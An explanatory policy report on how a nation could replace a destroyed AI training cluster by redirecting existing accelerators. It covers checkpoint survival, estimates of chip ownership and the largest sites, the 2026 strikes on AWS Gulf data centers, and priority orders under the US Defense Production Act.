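# Redirecting a nation's existing AI accelerators to replace a destroyed training cluster

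## What is lost with a training cluster and what could replace it

Companies train the most capable AI models on training clusters, which are very large groups of specialised chips, usually in one building or on one campus, with network links fast enough for all the chips to work on a single model at once. One training run can occupy a cluster for months. If an enemy destroyed a country's leading cluster during a run, the country might lose the run as well as the cluster.

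A large AI power that lost its biggest training cluster would still have most of its AI chips, because it has many times more than that cluster holds. The rest are in commercial clouds, at other AI companies and in data centers that run models for users. Nearly all of them are already being used for other people's work. The state can wait for factories to deliver new chips, or it can take some of the chips already in use and resume training the interrupted model on them.

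No state has publicly redirected its existing accelerators to replace a destroyed training cluster. The indirect evidence comes from companies that handed a cluster from one tenant to another, engineers who built clusters in a hurry or trained across several sites, emergency statutes that legislators wrote with steel or medicine in mind, and one quantitative model of strikes on data centers. None of it comes from the experience of a country under attack, and it fits some steps better than others.

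### The parts of a cluster

The chips are accelerators, processors that do the arithmetic of AI much faster than ordinary computer chips. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google makes TPUs, Amazon makes Trainium and Huawei makes Ascend. Because their speeds differ widely, analysts count capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 50,000 accelerators, each twice as fast as an H100 by that measure, counts as 100,000 H100e. The unit doesn't account for memory, networks or software, so two clusters with the same H100e can differ greatly in how well they train a model.

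Two networks connect the accelerators. The scale-up network, such as Nvidia's NVLink, provides very fast links within one server, rack or pod (a block of racks). It may connect eight chips or several thousand, depending on the maker. The slower scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins those groups into a cluster.

Storage gets less attention than it deserves. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that training speed for the Apertus language model on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, depended heavily on storage. Loading training data required many small, quick reads, while saving the model's progress required huge sequential writes, so the team put the two on different kinds of disk. A cluster with storage bought for other work may need similar changes before it can train a large model.

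The rest is heavy building equipment. DefenseScoop lists transformers, power supply, cooling and fire suppression alongside the servers. Accelerator racks draw far more power than ordinary server racks and many need liquid cooling, so they cannot simply be installed in an ordinary server hall.

### What each kind of work asks of the network

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. At each step, every group of accelerators processes its own slice of the data and computes how the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, should change. The groups then combine their results, update the model and begin the next step together. This is called synchronous training, and the slowest group limits its speed.

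A model with 70 billion parameters produces 70 billion proposed changes per step, or 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the cluster has to combine them over its network at every step, often within seconds. Engineers also have to split the model into pieces, because a frontier model does not fit on one chip. They usually mix three methods: different groups of chips take different data, different groups take different layers of the model, and several chips share a single calculation. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) groups these methods as "3D" parallelism. Sharing a calculation needs the scale-up network. The other two methods can run over the scale-out network, but if that network is poor, the chips spend their time waiting and utilisation (the share of the cluster's peak arithmetic speed that the run uses) drops.

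Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training, and only part of it needs a fast network. The model makes attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores each one. Training then makes the successful behaviour more likely. Rollouts do not depend on one another, so the machines that generate them don't need a fast link between them, but they do need to receive the updated model regularly. The machines that update the model still need a fast network, as in pre-training.

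Inference, running a finished model to answer requests, requires even less communication between machines. Each copy of the model fits in one server or rack and exchanges no data with the others, so an operator can build a good inference site with high-bandwidth links inside each rack and low-bandwidth links between racks. A state looking for replacement capacity could start rollouts at such a site with little change, but the site could be close to useless for pre-training. Its H100e figure would not reflect this difference.

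### What must survive somewhere else

Other accelerators can take over the training run only if a recent checkpoint, the training data, the code and the people who know how to use them survive the destruction of the cluster.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and its training state from which a run can resume. It is several times larger than the model released to users because it also stores extra numbers for every parameter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives about 840 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model, or 12 bytes per parameter: four for the parameter itself and four for each of two running averages kept by the optimiser (the rule for updating the model). In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a full pre-training checkpoint takes 7.7 terabytes, and the team saved one every 250 steps. A checkpoint for a large reinforcement-learning run takes 14.5 terabytes,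 and they saved one every second step.

Laboratories restart training from checkpoints every day because hardware fails often at this scale. *BitSnap* (2025) cites eight crashes a day during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1. In a 504-GPU run analysed in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), loading data and the checkpoint at startup took about 25 minutes. Laboratories have less practice restarting in a different building.

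The location of checkpoint copies matters more than their number. The fastest recovery schemes keep recent state as close to the chips as possible. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small, frequent checkpoints in the memory of the training servers and their neighbours, and sends the larger base checkpoints to remote storage for the rare case in which a whole cluster fails. But remote storage can still be on the same site, and if it is next to the accelerator hall, one attack can destroy both.

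Without an off-site checkpoint the run restarts from the beginning. A little algebra shows what that costs. Say the whole run needs *D* days on the old cluster and a fraction *f* of it was done when the strike came. The replacement takes *s* days to set up and then trains at *r* times the old speed. The run finishes

- *s* + (1 − *f*)*D*/*r* days after the strike with a fresh off-site checkpoint, and
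- *s* + *D*/*r* days after the strike without one.

If a 100-day training run was 80% complete when the cluster was destroyed, a replacement half as fast would need 40 days to finish it if the checkpoints survived, or 200 days if they were lost and training had to start over. Destroying the checkpoints along with the chips therefore multiplies the remaining training time by five, and making up that difference with more commandeered accelerators would be expensive.

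Preventing this loss is easy by comparison. Over a dedicated link of 100 gigabits per second, a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint would ideally take roughly ten minutes to send to another region, and a 14.5-terabyte one about twenty, though real transfers are slower. An operator needn't send every checkpoint, because a copy every few hours limits the loss to a few hours. Common training software splits a checkpoint's state across hundreds or thousands of files, so a half-finished transfer may be worthless. The operator therefore has to keep the last complete copy until the next one has fully arrived.

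Training data is bulkier but changes slowly. Twenty trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) take up about 80 terabytes at four bytes each, and images and video add far more. The team also needs the record of which data the model has already seen. Code is small and easy to duplicate, although for reinforcement learning it includes the task environments and the programs that score attempts. People are harder to replace. Researchers often work far from the cluster and would probably survive an attack on it, but the technicians who keep it running work inside. A state could also take over a cluster whose staff have never run a training job of this size.

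### Why anyone expects such an attack

Most of the expectation rests on an argument about rival states, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in 2025 under the name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates it briefly. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task, might give the first state to build it an advantage that nobody could undo. Rivals who see this coming will threaten to sabotage the project, by anything from quietly corrupting a training run to bombing the data center. If every side's project is vulnerable to sabotage in the same way, the threat could hold them all back, much as the prospect of nuclear retaliation restrains nuclear powers.

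The argument depends on sabotage setting the victim back for a long time. If the victim can resume the training run within weeks on chips from its own commercial clouds, the threat of sabotage is weaker, though how much weaker is disputed.

In March 2026 Iran, at war with the United States and Israel, struck large data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *Securing the Stack* (2026), by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, describes this as the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centers. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the strikes and gave Amazon's support for the US military as its reason, as Haranas reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). The sites were general cloud facilities that served banks and delivery apps, and Iran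 was not trying to stop a training run. The episode is therefore weak evidence for MAIM, but it is the best evidence there is of what happens to a data center under fire.

AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power and some distance between them. Amazon reported in its first notice, quoted by 404 Media, that "objects" had hit one UAE zone on 1 March. A fire broke out, and the fire department cut off both the mains power and the generators. Amazon then had to wait for permission to switch them back on. A second zone also lost power, and customers could not start new rented servers anywhere in the region, according to updates in MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities*. Amazon later confirmed that drones had directly struck two UAE facilities and that another had landed close enough to a Bahrain site to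 damage it. The company listed structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from the firefighting, as Chan reported in *Iran’s revenge* (2026) for the Associated Press.

The strike may have damaged surprisingly few machines. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* summarises an internal Amazon document that Business Insider obtained. In the Dubai building with the worst damage, 14 racks of servers were out of operation and the strike had affected five more. Water had got in and the cooling had failed. If those second-hand figures are right, the loss of power, cooling and access contributed more to the outage than blast damage to the computers. A strike on a training cluster might likewise leave many accelerators intact in a building that cannot run them.

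At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months, according to *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (Khaleej Times, 2026). By then a second Bahrain zone had also failed, which took the whole region offline. In mid-September Amazon gave up on all data that existed only in Bahrain or only in the worst-hit UAE zone. It said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* (Reuters, in The Times of Israel). The zones of an AWS region all lie within 100 kilometres of one another, so off-site copies of a checkpoint should be kept considerably further away than that.

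Most customers recovered because they moved their workloads elsewhere. Amazon had advised them to leave after the first strikes, and most of those in Bahrain left before the second zone failed. They restored backups or copied whatever was still accessible. According to Centrum.cz, the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem switched regions overnight. The news site EnterpriseAM also moved, and restored its missing data by hand from its office systems.

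These moves are encouraging for anyone who has kept a copy, but moving a training run would be harder. AWS had spare servers in Europe, Asia and America, and a delivery app can run on ordinary servers like these. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of accelerators on one good network, and nobody keeps a cluster like that idle.

The Gulf sites remain in danger. Iranian officials renewed their threats against AI and data companies in October 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), and the UAE was considering whether to spread its planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country.

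### Take over, move or wait

A state that wants to resume its training run before factories can supply replacement hardware has two options. The first is to take over a source cluster (an existing cluster whose capacity it reassigns) in place. The chips, cables and cooling stay where they are, and only the checkpoint, data and code have to be moved. Existing users need not lose their work, because operators already save and suspend jobs to make way for more urgent ones. The drawback is that the state has to accept the owner's choice of chip and network, and the cluster may well be too small. The state may then need several clusters at once, in different cities.

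The other option is to switch off accelerators at scattered sites, truck them to one place and rebuild them as a single cluster. In principle, this produces a cluster suited to the training run. However, the chips can't be used while they are in transit, and the receiving site must already have the power, cooling and network to run them.

The third course is to wait for new production. This disrupts no one's business and requires no emergency powers, unless the state puts its orders ahead of other buyers'. But the same enemy may have attacked the chip factories, and new chips need a building with power, just as old ones do. The American Security Project cites an estimate that 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, and names limited power supply as the main constraint on construction. A state could also commandeer clusters until its new chips arrive, then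 return them to their owners.

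## How many accelerators a country has, who holds them and how the state would find them

To train on existing accelerators, a state needs enough of them, in large enough groups and within its legal reach. No government publishes a full count. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how many chips manufacturers have sold, who owns them, who uses them and how much capacity the largest sites have.

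### The fleet and its owners

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because new racks take weeks or months to install. About 16 million were running if the lag between sale and use was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two. The stock had roughly tripled during 2025 and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, so these figures are too low for the end of 2026.

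On these figures, at least four million H100e had been sold but were not yet running, which is more than any single site in the world holds. They were in warehouses, on trucks or in half-finished halls. Redirecting them would interrupt nobody's work, though they would still need a building with power. The four million is a rough guess, because Epoch assumed the lag between sale and operation and did not count the idle chips.

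Five US companies, often called hyperscalers, held over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of that was in its own TPUs. Chinese customers had just over 5%, less than any one of the leading US companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in late 2025, which means a government that had to act quickly would have fewer owners to contact.

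These numbers describe purchases, and nobody has counted the machines themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines the makers' reported revenue with chip prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of its 90% intervals span about a factor of two. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed some shipment totals, and least confident in its Amazon figures. For the ownership data, Epoch then divided the chips among buyers using company accounts and reports of large orders.

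### Owned, used and located

A state that takes over a cluster gives its order to the owner, but the user loses the capacity, and these are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what the five largest US developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference together:

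| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown of the other 62%, but suggests it was used by smaller language-model companies, firms that run openly available models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements, generate images or do biology. In theory, a state could therefore find a lot of capacity without taking any from a frontier laboratory.

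Some rows have better evidence than others. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data center power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. At roughly 945 H100e per megawatt for a recent mix, 1,900 megawatts is equivalent to about 1.8 million H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, so the OpenAI figure is fairly reliable. The Anthropic figure rests mainly on a memo from OpenAI to its own investors, which estimated Anthropic's power at 1.4 gigawatts. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI laboratories, advertising and, at Google, cloud customers.

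A government needs to know where chips are, not just who owns or uses them, to tell which ones it can physically reach. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't give locations and notes only that US hyperscalers commonly build abroad. For example, Oracle has a site at Batam in Indonesia, and Microsoft uses one at Sines in Portugal. The US-owned fleet is therefore larger than the fleet on US soil, but nobody has published the difference.

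For China the choice of definition changes the answer by a factor of nearly three. Epoch's "just over 5%" comes to about a million H100e, and Chip Briefing's *Weekly* gives a similar figure for Chinese companies, 1.16 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, because it also counts smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its parts are

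- about 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips, most of them Huawei's,
- about 460,000 of chips bought legally from Nvidia and AMD,
- about 452,000 of smuggled chips, and
- about 1,026,000 rented remotely, with Southeast Asia the largest contributor.

Beijing could not requisition the rented chips because they are in data centers in other countries. It could order a Chinese company to hand over its rental contract, but the host country or the chips' owner could then cut off access. Excluding the rented chips leaves about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China.

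The smuggling figure is the weakest part of that estimate. A single news story, about a plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, moved ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. One rough check on the total comes from a reader's comment under the article, which cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second). The comment doesn't give the precision. That capacity would equal about 1.6 million H100e at 16 bits, close to the in-country estimate, but only 0.8 million at 8 bits.

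### The largest sites

A national total is of limited use for pre-training, which needs many chips on one network. Individual sites matter more, and they are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that AI data centers produce so much heat that most have rows of cooling units outside or on the roof. Analysts identify the type of unit, count the units and their fans, and use a model based on hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the site can remove. This gives the power available to the computing equipment. They divide that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, to get the number of chips, then multiply by the chip's 8-bit speed to get the site's total computing capacity. If the owner hasn't disclosed which chips it installed, they infer the type from what it was buying a quarter earlier.

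About 80% of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some sites have better evidence, such as Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, where the company's stock-market filing gives the chip numbers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses those numbers to estimate 1.112 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the site in August 2026, or about 440,000 Nvidia chips, each worth roughly two and a half H100s.

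The late November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* lists these five sites at the top. The capacities are estimates of what was already running.

| Site | H100e | Chips | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | mainly Nvidia | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | Amazon Trainium | Amazon | Anthropic |
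| Prometheus, Ohio | 770,000 | mainly Nvidia | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 769,000 | mainly Nvidia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

The users come from earlier editions and may have changed. Epoch AI's pages also differ on which site is the largest. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, puts New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 second with 946. In the newer edition, Colossus 2 has grown to 1,246 megawatts and is the largest by both power and H100e. A planner would have to check the date on any such list because, according to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

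Projections need even more care, because a state can only take over accelerators that exist when it acts. In its June 2026 edition, Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach 1.0 million H100e at the start of November, and the site reached that level by the end of the month. Epoch AI also expected Meta's Prometheus to reach 1.0 million by October, but it was still at 770,000 in late November. The same edition projected that Meta's Hyperion site would have 3.7 million in January 2028, but nothing was running there in June 2026.

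### Replacing 1.1 million H100e

Suppose the United States loses a site of 1.1 million H100e, the size of Colossus 2 in August 2026. The five hyperscalers had bought about 14.2 million H100e by the end of 2025, and the loss equals about 8% of that. If their fleet kept tripling each year after that, it had grown to about 28 million H100e by August 2026, and the loss would be closer to 4%.

The two largest sites would together replace the missing capacity. Abilene alone provides 93% of it, and New Carlisle brings the total to 1.84 million H100e. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's chips, which may not suit a model whose code was written for Nvidia's, but Abilene and Prometheus together provide 1.79 million. Either pair would even replace Colossus 2 at its November size. The state would need three sites if it could use only half of each, or if the mixed clusters trained half as efficiently as the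 old one.

The answer is also two on the June 2026 figures, when Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta led with about 750,000 H100e each. The number stays low because several companies are racing to build sites of similar size. If one company built a site far larger than the others, that site would be much harder to replace.

The count of two may be too high, because one site can contain several smaller clusters. Epoch AI groups buildings into one site when they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, whether or not a network joins them. Owners also divide sites among users and run many jobs at once. A site with 1 million H100e might be four clusters of 250,000 each.

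It also assumes that the state is willing to take capacity from other frontier developers, since all of the top five sites serve at least one. If the state spares them, it has far fewer large sites to choose from. In Epoch AI's June data, only seven US sites were running without a listed link to one of the five big developers or their parent companies. The largest, CoreWeave's in Denton, Texas, had 130,000 H100e, and all seven together had about 465,000, or 42% of what the state would need. Some of them may serve a frontier developer under an unannounced contract.

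Epoch's 99 sites account for an estimated 45% of the world's AI capacity (90% interval: 30% to 78%), and the rest is mostly in smaller or older data centers. So the United States has many accelerators outside the frontier laboratories, but few known sites with a hundred thousand of them. A state that wants to replace a frontier training cluster quickly will probably have to take over another frontier cluster.

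The same calculation for China gives a similar share at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e in August 2026, using Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and projects 141,000 in early 2028. Losing the site at its August 2026 size would remove about 7% of the 1.16 million H100e that Chinese companies hold on the narrower estimate, or 4.5% of the 1.8 million that may be inside the country. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, which Epoch AI put at about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, could cover the loss alone, provided that software written for Huawei's chips runs there. If Zhangbei were destroyed instead, Horinger would replace only 62% of its capacity.

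China could not replace 1.1 million H100e in this way, because it would need almost 14 sites the size of Horinger. But no known Chinese site has that much computing power, so losing the largest one would leave less to replace. China's main difficulty is that its chips are so varied. They include two generations from Huawei, products from at least nine other Chinese makers, several Nvidia models and an unknown number of smuggled chips. About 1.5 million are Nvidia H20s, which are slow at arithmetic but have a lot of fast memory, so they suit inference better than training. Together they equal only 224,000 H100e.

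### Which clusters to take first

The state would turn first to large sites with a single user. At New Carlisle it would deal with one owner, Amazon, and displace one main user, Anthropic, on one family of chips. A site built for a large developer is also more likely to have the network, storage and staff for a long training run. Handing over a whole site of this kind has a precedent, since SpaceXAI rented all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic in 2026. But the state would be stopping or slowing one national AI project to rescue another, which makes sense only if it cares much more about the interrupted run.

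Cloud regions hold more capacity in total, but hundreds of customers may share one. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. At the end of 2025, that half would have been around 2 million H100e in operation, some of it running Google's own Gemini models for business customers. To free a large block of neighbouring racks, the operator has to suspend or move many tenants, some of which will be hospitals, banks or government agencies. Cloud companies do have the software and experience to do this.

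Inference fleets can generate rollouts but can't do pre-training, so they rank below the other two sources unless the interrupted run had already reached reinforcement learning. In that case they rank higher, perhaps first for the rollouts. The developer that lost its cluster might not need the state's help, because it could use its own inference fleet. OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so it had the equivalent of roughly 870,000 H100s serving users at the end of that year. It could switch some of that capacity to rollouts and accept slower service or fewer customers.

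The state would not have to seize government supercomputers, and their staff are used to running very large jobs. But even the big scientific machines hold only tens of thousands of accelerators, so several together would supply only a fraction of 1.1 million H100e. A state at war may also want them for weapons research, codebreaking or weather forecasting. Supercomputers would be most useful in the first days, when a small team could use one to check that the surviving checkpoint loads and trains correctly on the new chips.

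Servers that ordinary companies own in small lots are the lowest priority, and a state could reasonably ignore them. Even if the average lot were 1,000 H100e, a large purchase for a company outside the AI industry, replacing the lost site would take 1,100 lots, each with its own owner, building, network and technicians. If each lot were a single eight-GPU server, it would take 137,500. A small lot requires almost as much legal and technical work as a large one. None of the lots could take part in ordinary synchronous pre-training over an office internet connection. They could generate rollouts, but each would need a copy of the unfinished model, giving the enemy that bombed the main cluster about a thousand poorly guarded places to steal it from.

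### What the government knows

Most of the information a state needs is in the records of a few companies. Five of them own over 70% of the world's capacity, so US officials could learn a great deal by asking those five, plus SpaceXAI, CoreWeave and a few others. They could also ask Nvidia and the companies that assemble its servers where they delivered the servers. But companies answer such questions slowly when they have reasons to object. Two inventories may also use different names for the same building, and it would be better to discover this before a strike than in the days after it.

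Public records would help a government locate data centers. Epoch AI's analysts find sites through air-quality permits for backup generators, building permits, tax agreements and requests for grid power, all of which state and local authorities already hold. These records are much less useful for learning what is inside. Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a site or how much of it each user has, because those contracts are often secret. Permits also don't describe the network between the racks.

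The United States briefly planned to collect some of this information directly. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large AI computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty covered machines in one data center with links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100e at 8-bit precision. All the sites in the table above would have qualified, as would one the size of Horinger. The department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

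Even in force, the order would not have given the government enough information for a usable plan. It required three facts about each cluster, but a state preparing to take one over also needs the chip model, the size of the scale-up network, the speed of the scale-out network and storage, the current tenants and the names of the people who run it. This information must also be current. Colossus 2's capacity grew by about a third between August and late November 2026, so an annual register would be badly out of date.

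Reporting rules since then have mostly had other purposes. The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and related figures every year. These reports show officials where the large data centers are, but not how many accelerators they contain. In the United States, the Biden administration floated a rule in January 2024 that would make cloud companies identify their customers, and ChinaTalk was still calling for one in 2026. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none would say. The rule would be meant to enforce export controls, but its records would also show which tenants a takeover would displace.

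The Chinese government probably knows more about construction on its own territory. Local authorities near Horinger announced in September 2026 that one of the site's buildings had passed its completion filing, and a reported occupancy rate of about 76% of racks in the surrounding data center zone gives officials an idea of how much is in use. But the government has trouble tracking smuggled chips, because their owners have good reasons to keep them off any list, even a domestic one. Those chips may be a quarter of the capacity inside the country.

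An enemy would also want any such register, because an attacker who knows which two sites would replace the first can plan to hit all three. Epoch already publishes the location, size and often the user of the largest American sites, so keeping the register secret would do little to protect the biggest replacement clusters. Secrecy could do more to protect mid-sized clusters, whose networks and tenants are not public.

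## United States law on taking over private computing capacity

The companies that own the replacement clusters might hand them over willingly after an attack on their own country. If a company refuses, or wants legal protection before it cuts off its customers, the US government needs a statute. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law, fits best. It lets the President require a company to fill defense orders before its other orders, but it does not let the President seize the company's property. The statutes that do allow seizure are poorly suited to data centers.

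### Whether the Act is in force

The Act's main powers are in force until 11 December 2026. Congress passed the Act in September 1950 with an expiry date and has renewed it at least 53 times since, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Recent renewals have been short. A defense bill of December 2025 moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest extension, section 2004 of the stopgap spending bill H.R. 6500, moved it to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The President signed that bill on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

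Congress may extend the Act again in the next stopgap bill. In the final weeks of the session, lawmakers faced an 11 December deadline for funding the government and had not agreed on spending totals, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act until September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate companion bill by mid-August.

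The powers have lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The first lapse covered all of the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush responded in January 1991 with an executive order based on older procurement statutes. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. They can arguably still place new orders under existing priority contracts that leave quantities open. A government could therefore prepare for a lapse by signing such contracts with several cloud companies.

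Four sections of the Act do not expire. One protects companies from lawsuits over harm they cause by obeying an order. Another covers voluntary agreements with industry. The administration used it for munitions in June 2026, CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

### How a priority order works

Section 101 of the Act contains two powers. The President can require a company to perform a defense contract before its other contracts, and can make any capable company accept such a contract. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding what they may be used for and by whom. A Commerce Department regulation, 15 CFR part 700, turns both powers into a working procedure. A priority order goes through these steps:

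1. The Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security determines that a program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.
2. An agency or its contractor sends the supplier an order with a priority rating. An order rated DO goes ahead of all unrated work, and one rated DX also goes ahead of DO orders. The Pentagon's leadership reserves DX for its most urgent programs.
3. The supplier accepts or rejects the order in writing, within 15 working days for DO and 10 for DX. In an emergency that has already happened, the order can set a limit as short as six hours.
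4. The supplier reschedules other customers' work if it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date. It also passes the rating on to its own suppliers for anything it needs.
5. If the supplier disobeys, the government can ask a federal court to enforce the order. Wilful disobedience is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

The fine is trivial for a cloud company, so the court order matters more. Federal officers could not simply enter the building and start using the machines.

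Section 101(b) of the Defense Production Act requires two further findings from the President only when the government controls the general distribution of a material in the marketplace. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. An order to one cloud company does not control general distribution, though a direction covering every large cluster in the country might. The Congressional Research Service and *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) both describe the findings as a condition of using these powers, which makes the powers look harder to use than the statute does. This disagreement would probably cause little delay, because after a strike the President could make both findings about accelerators in an afternoon.

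H.R. 7688 would also let the President use the section only to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. He could declare an emergency within hours of an attack, so the condition would barely slow the response. It would interfere more with preparation, because the government could no longer use priority orders in ordinary peacetime to reserve capacity or run a rehearsal.

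### Allocation

The regulation provides for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for future priority orders. An allotment caps how much of something a company may use for a given purpose. A directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it, and can divert a service or facility from one use to another. For example, a directive could require a cloud company to stop serving advertising models on a cluster and make the cluster available for training.

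Under the regulation, however, the government may use allocation only if priority orders cannot meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. It must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers and may not make any company give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. This works for steel, because every mill can give up a tenth of its output, but a tenth of every company's accelerators would be nearly useless for pre-training. The government would have to argue that only a few sites can supply what it needs, or ask Commerce to amend the regulation.

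Officials also have little practice with allocation. The government used it widely during the Korean War and then hardly at all until April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted exports of masks and gloves.

### Whether rented computing counts

Nobody appears to have tested in court whether section 101 covers rented accelerators, but the definitions are broad. "Services" include any effort needed for the use of an industrial resource or critical technology item, or for other national defense programs. "Facilities" include buildings and services related to their use, which describes a data center fairly well. Chips are "materials", a category that also includes services ancillary to the use of a material. The Commerce regulation covers products and services of any kind.

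Dodge similarly argues that GPUs probably qualify as an industrial resource or a critical technology item, and suggests that the same reasoning could cover other parts of a cloud, such as cables. He proposes that the government buy new GPUs ahead of other buyers and build a public cloud, so he does not address removing existing customers from a cloud that is already running.

The purpose must also count as national defense. This is easy to show if the Pentagon is paying for the model. If the destroyed cluster was training a commercial model, the government would need another argument, and Dodge provides most of it. In 2003 Congress added the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, including computer systems, to the Act's definition of national defense. The government could argue that the takeover restores capacity the enemy destroyed. The argument is weaker if the destroyed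 cluster was one company's research machine and no hospital, bank or agency depended on it.

The Commerce regulation does not apply to certain communications services, which come under a separate executive order. If a state trains across sites in different cities, this exclusion might cover the leased fibre between them, though it does not cover the accelerators at each site.

### An order to a cloud company

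Suppose the Pentagon already has a contract with the developer that lost its cluster, and wants 100,000 accelerators from a cloud company. The order might contain

- a DX rating with the symbol A7, for electronic and communications equipment,
- the service, which is exclusive use of 100,000 Nvidia B200s on one InfiniBand network, with storage and the operator's usual technicians,
- the dates, with half the cluster due on 15 January and the rest on 22 January, for 100 days (the regulation does not accept "as soon as possible" as a date),
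- the price, at the company's ordinary rate for a reservation of that size,
- a demand for an answer within six hours, and
- a signature and a standard sentence that certifies the order for national defense use.

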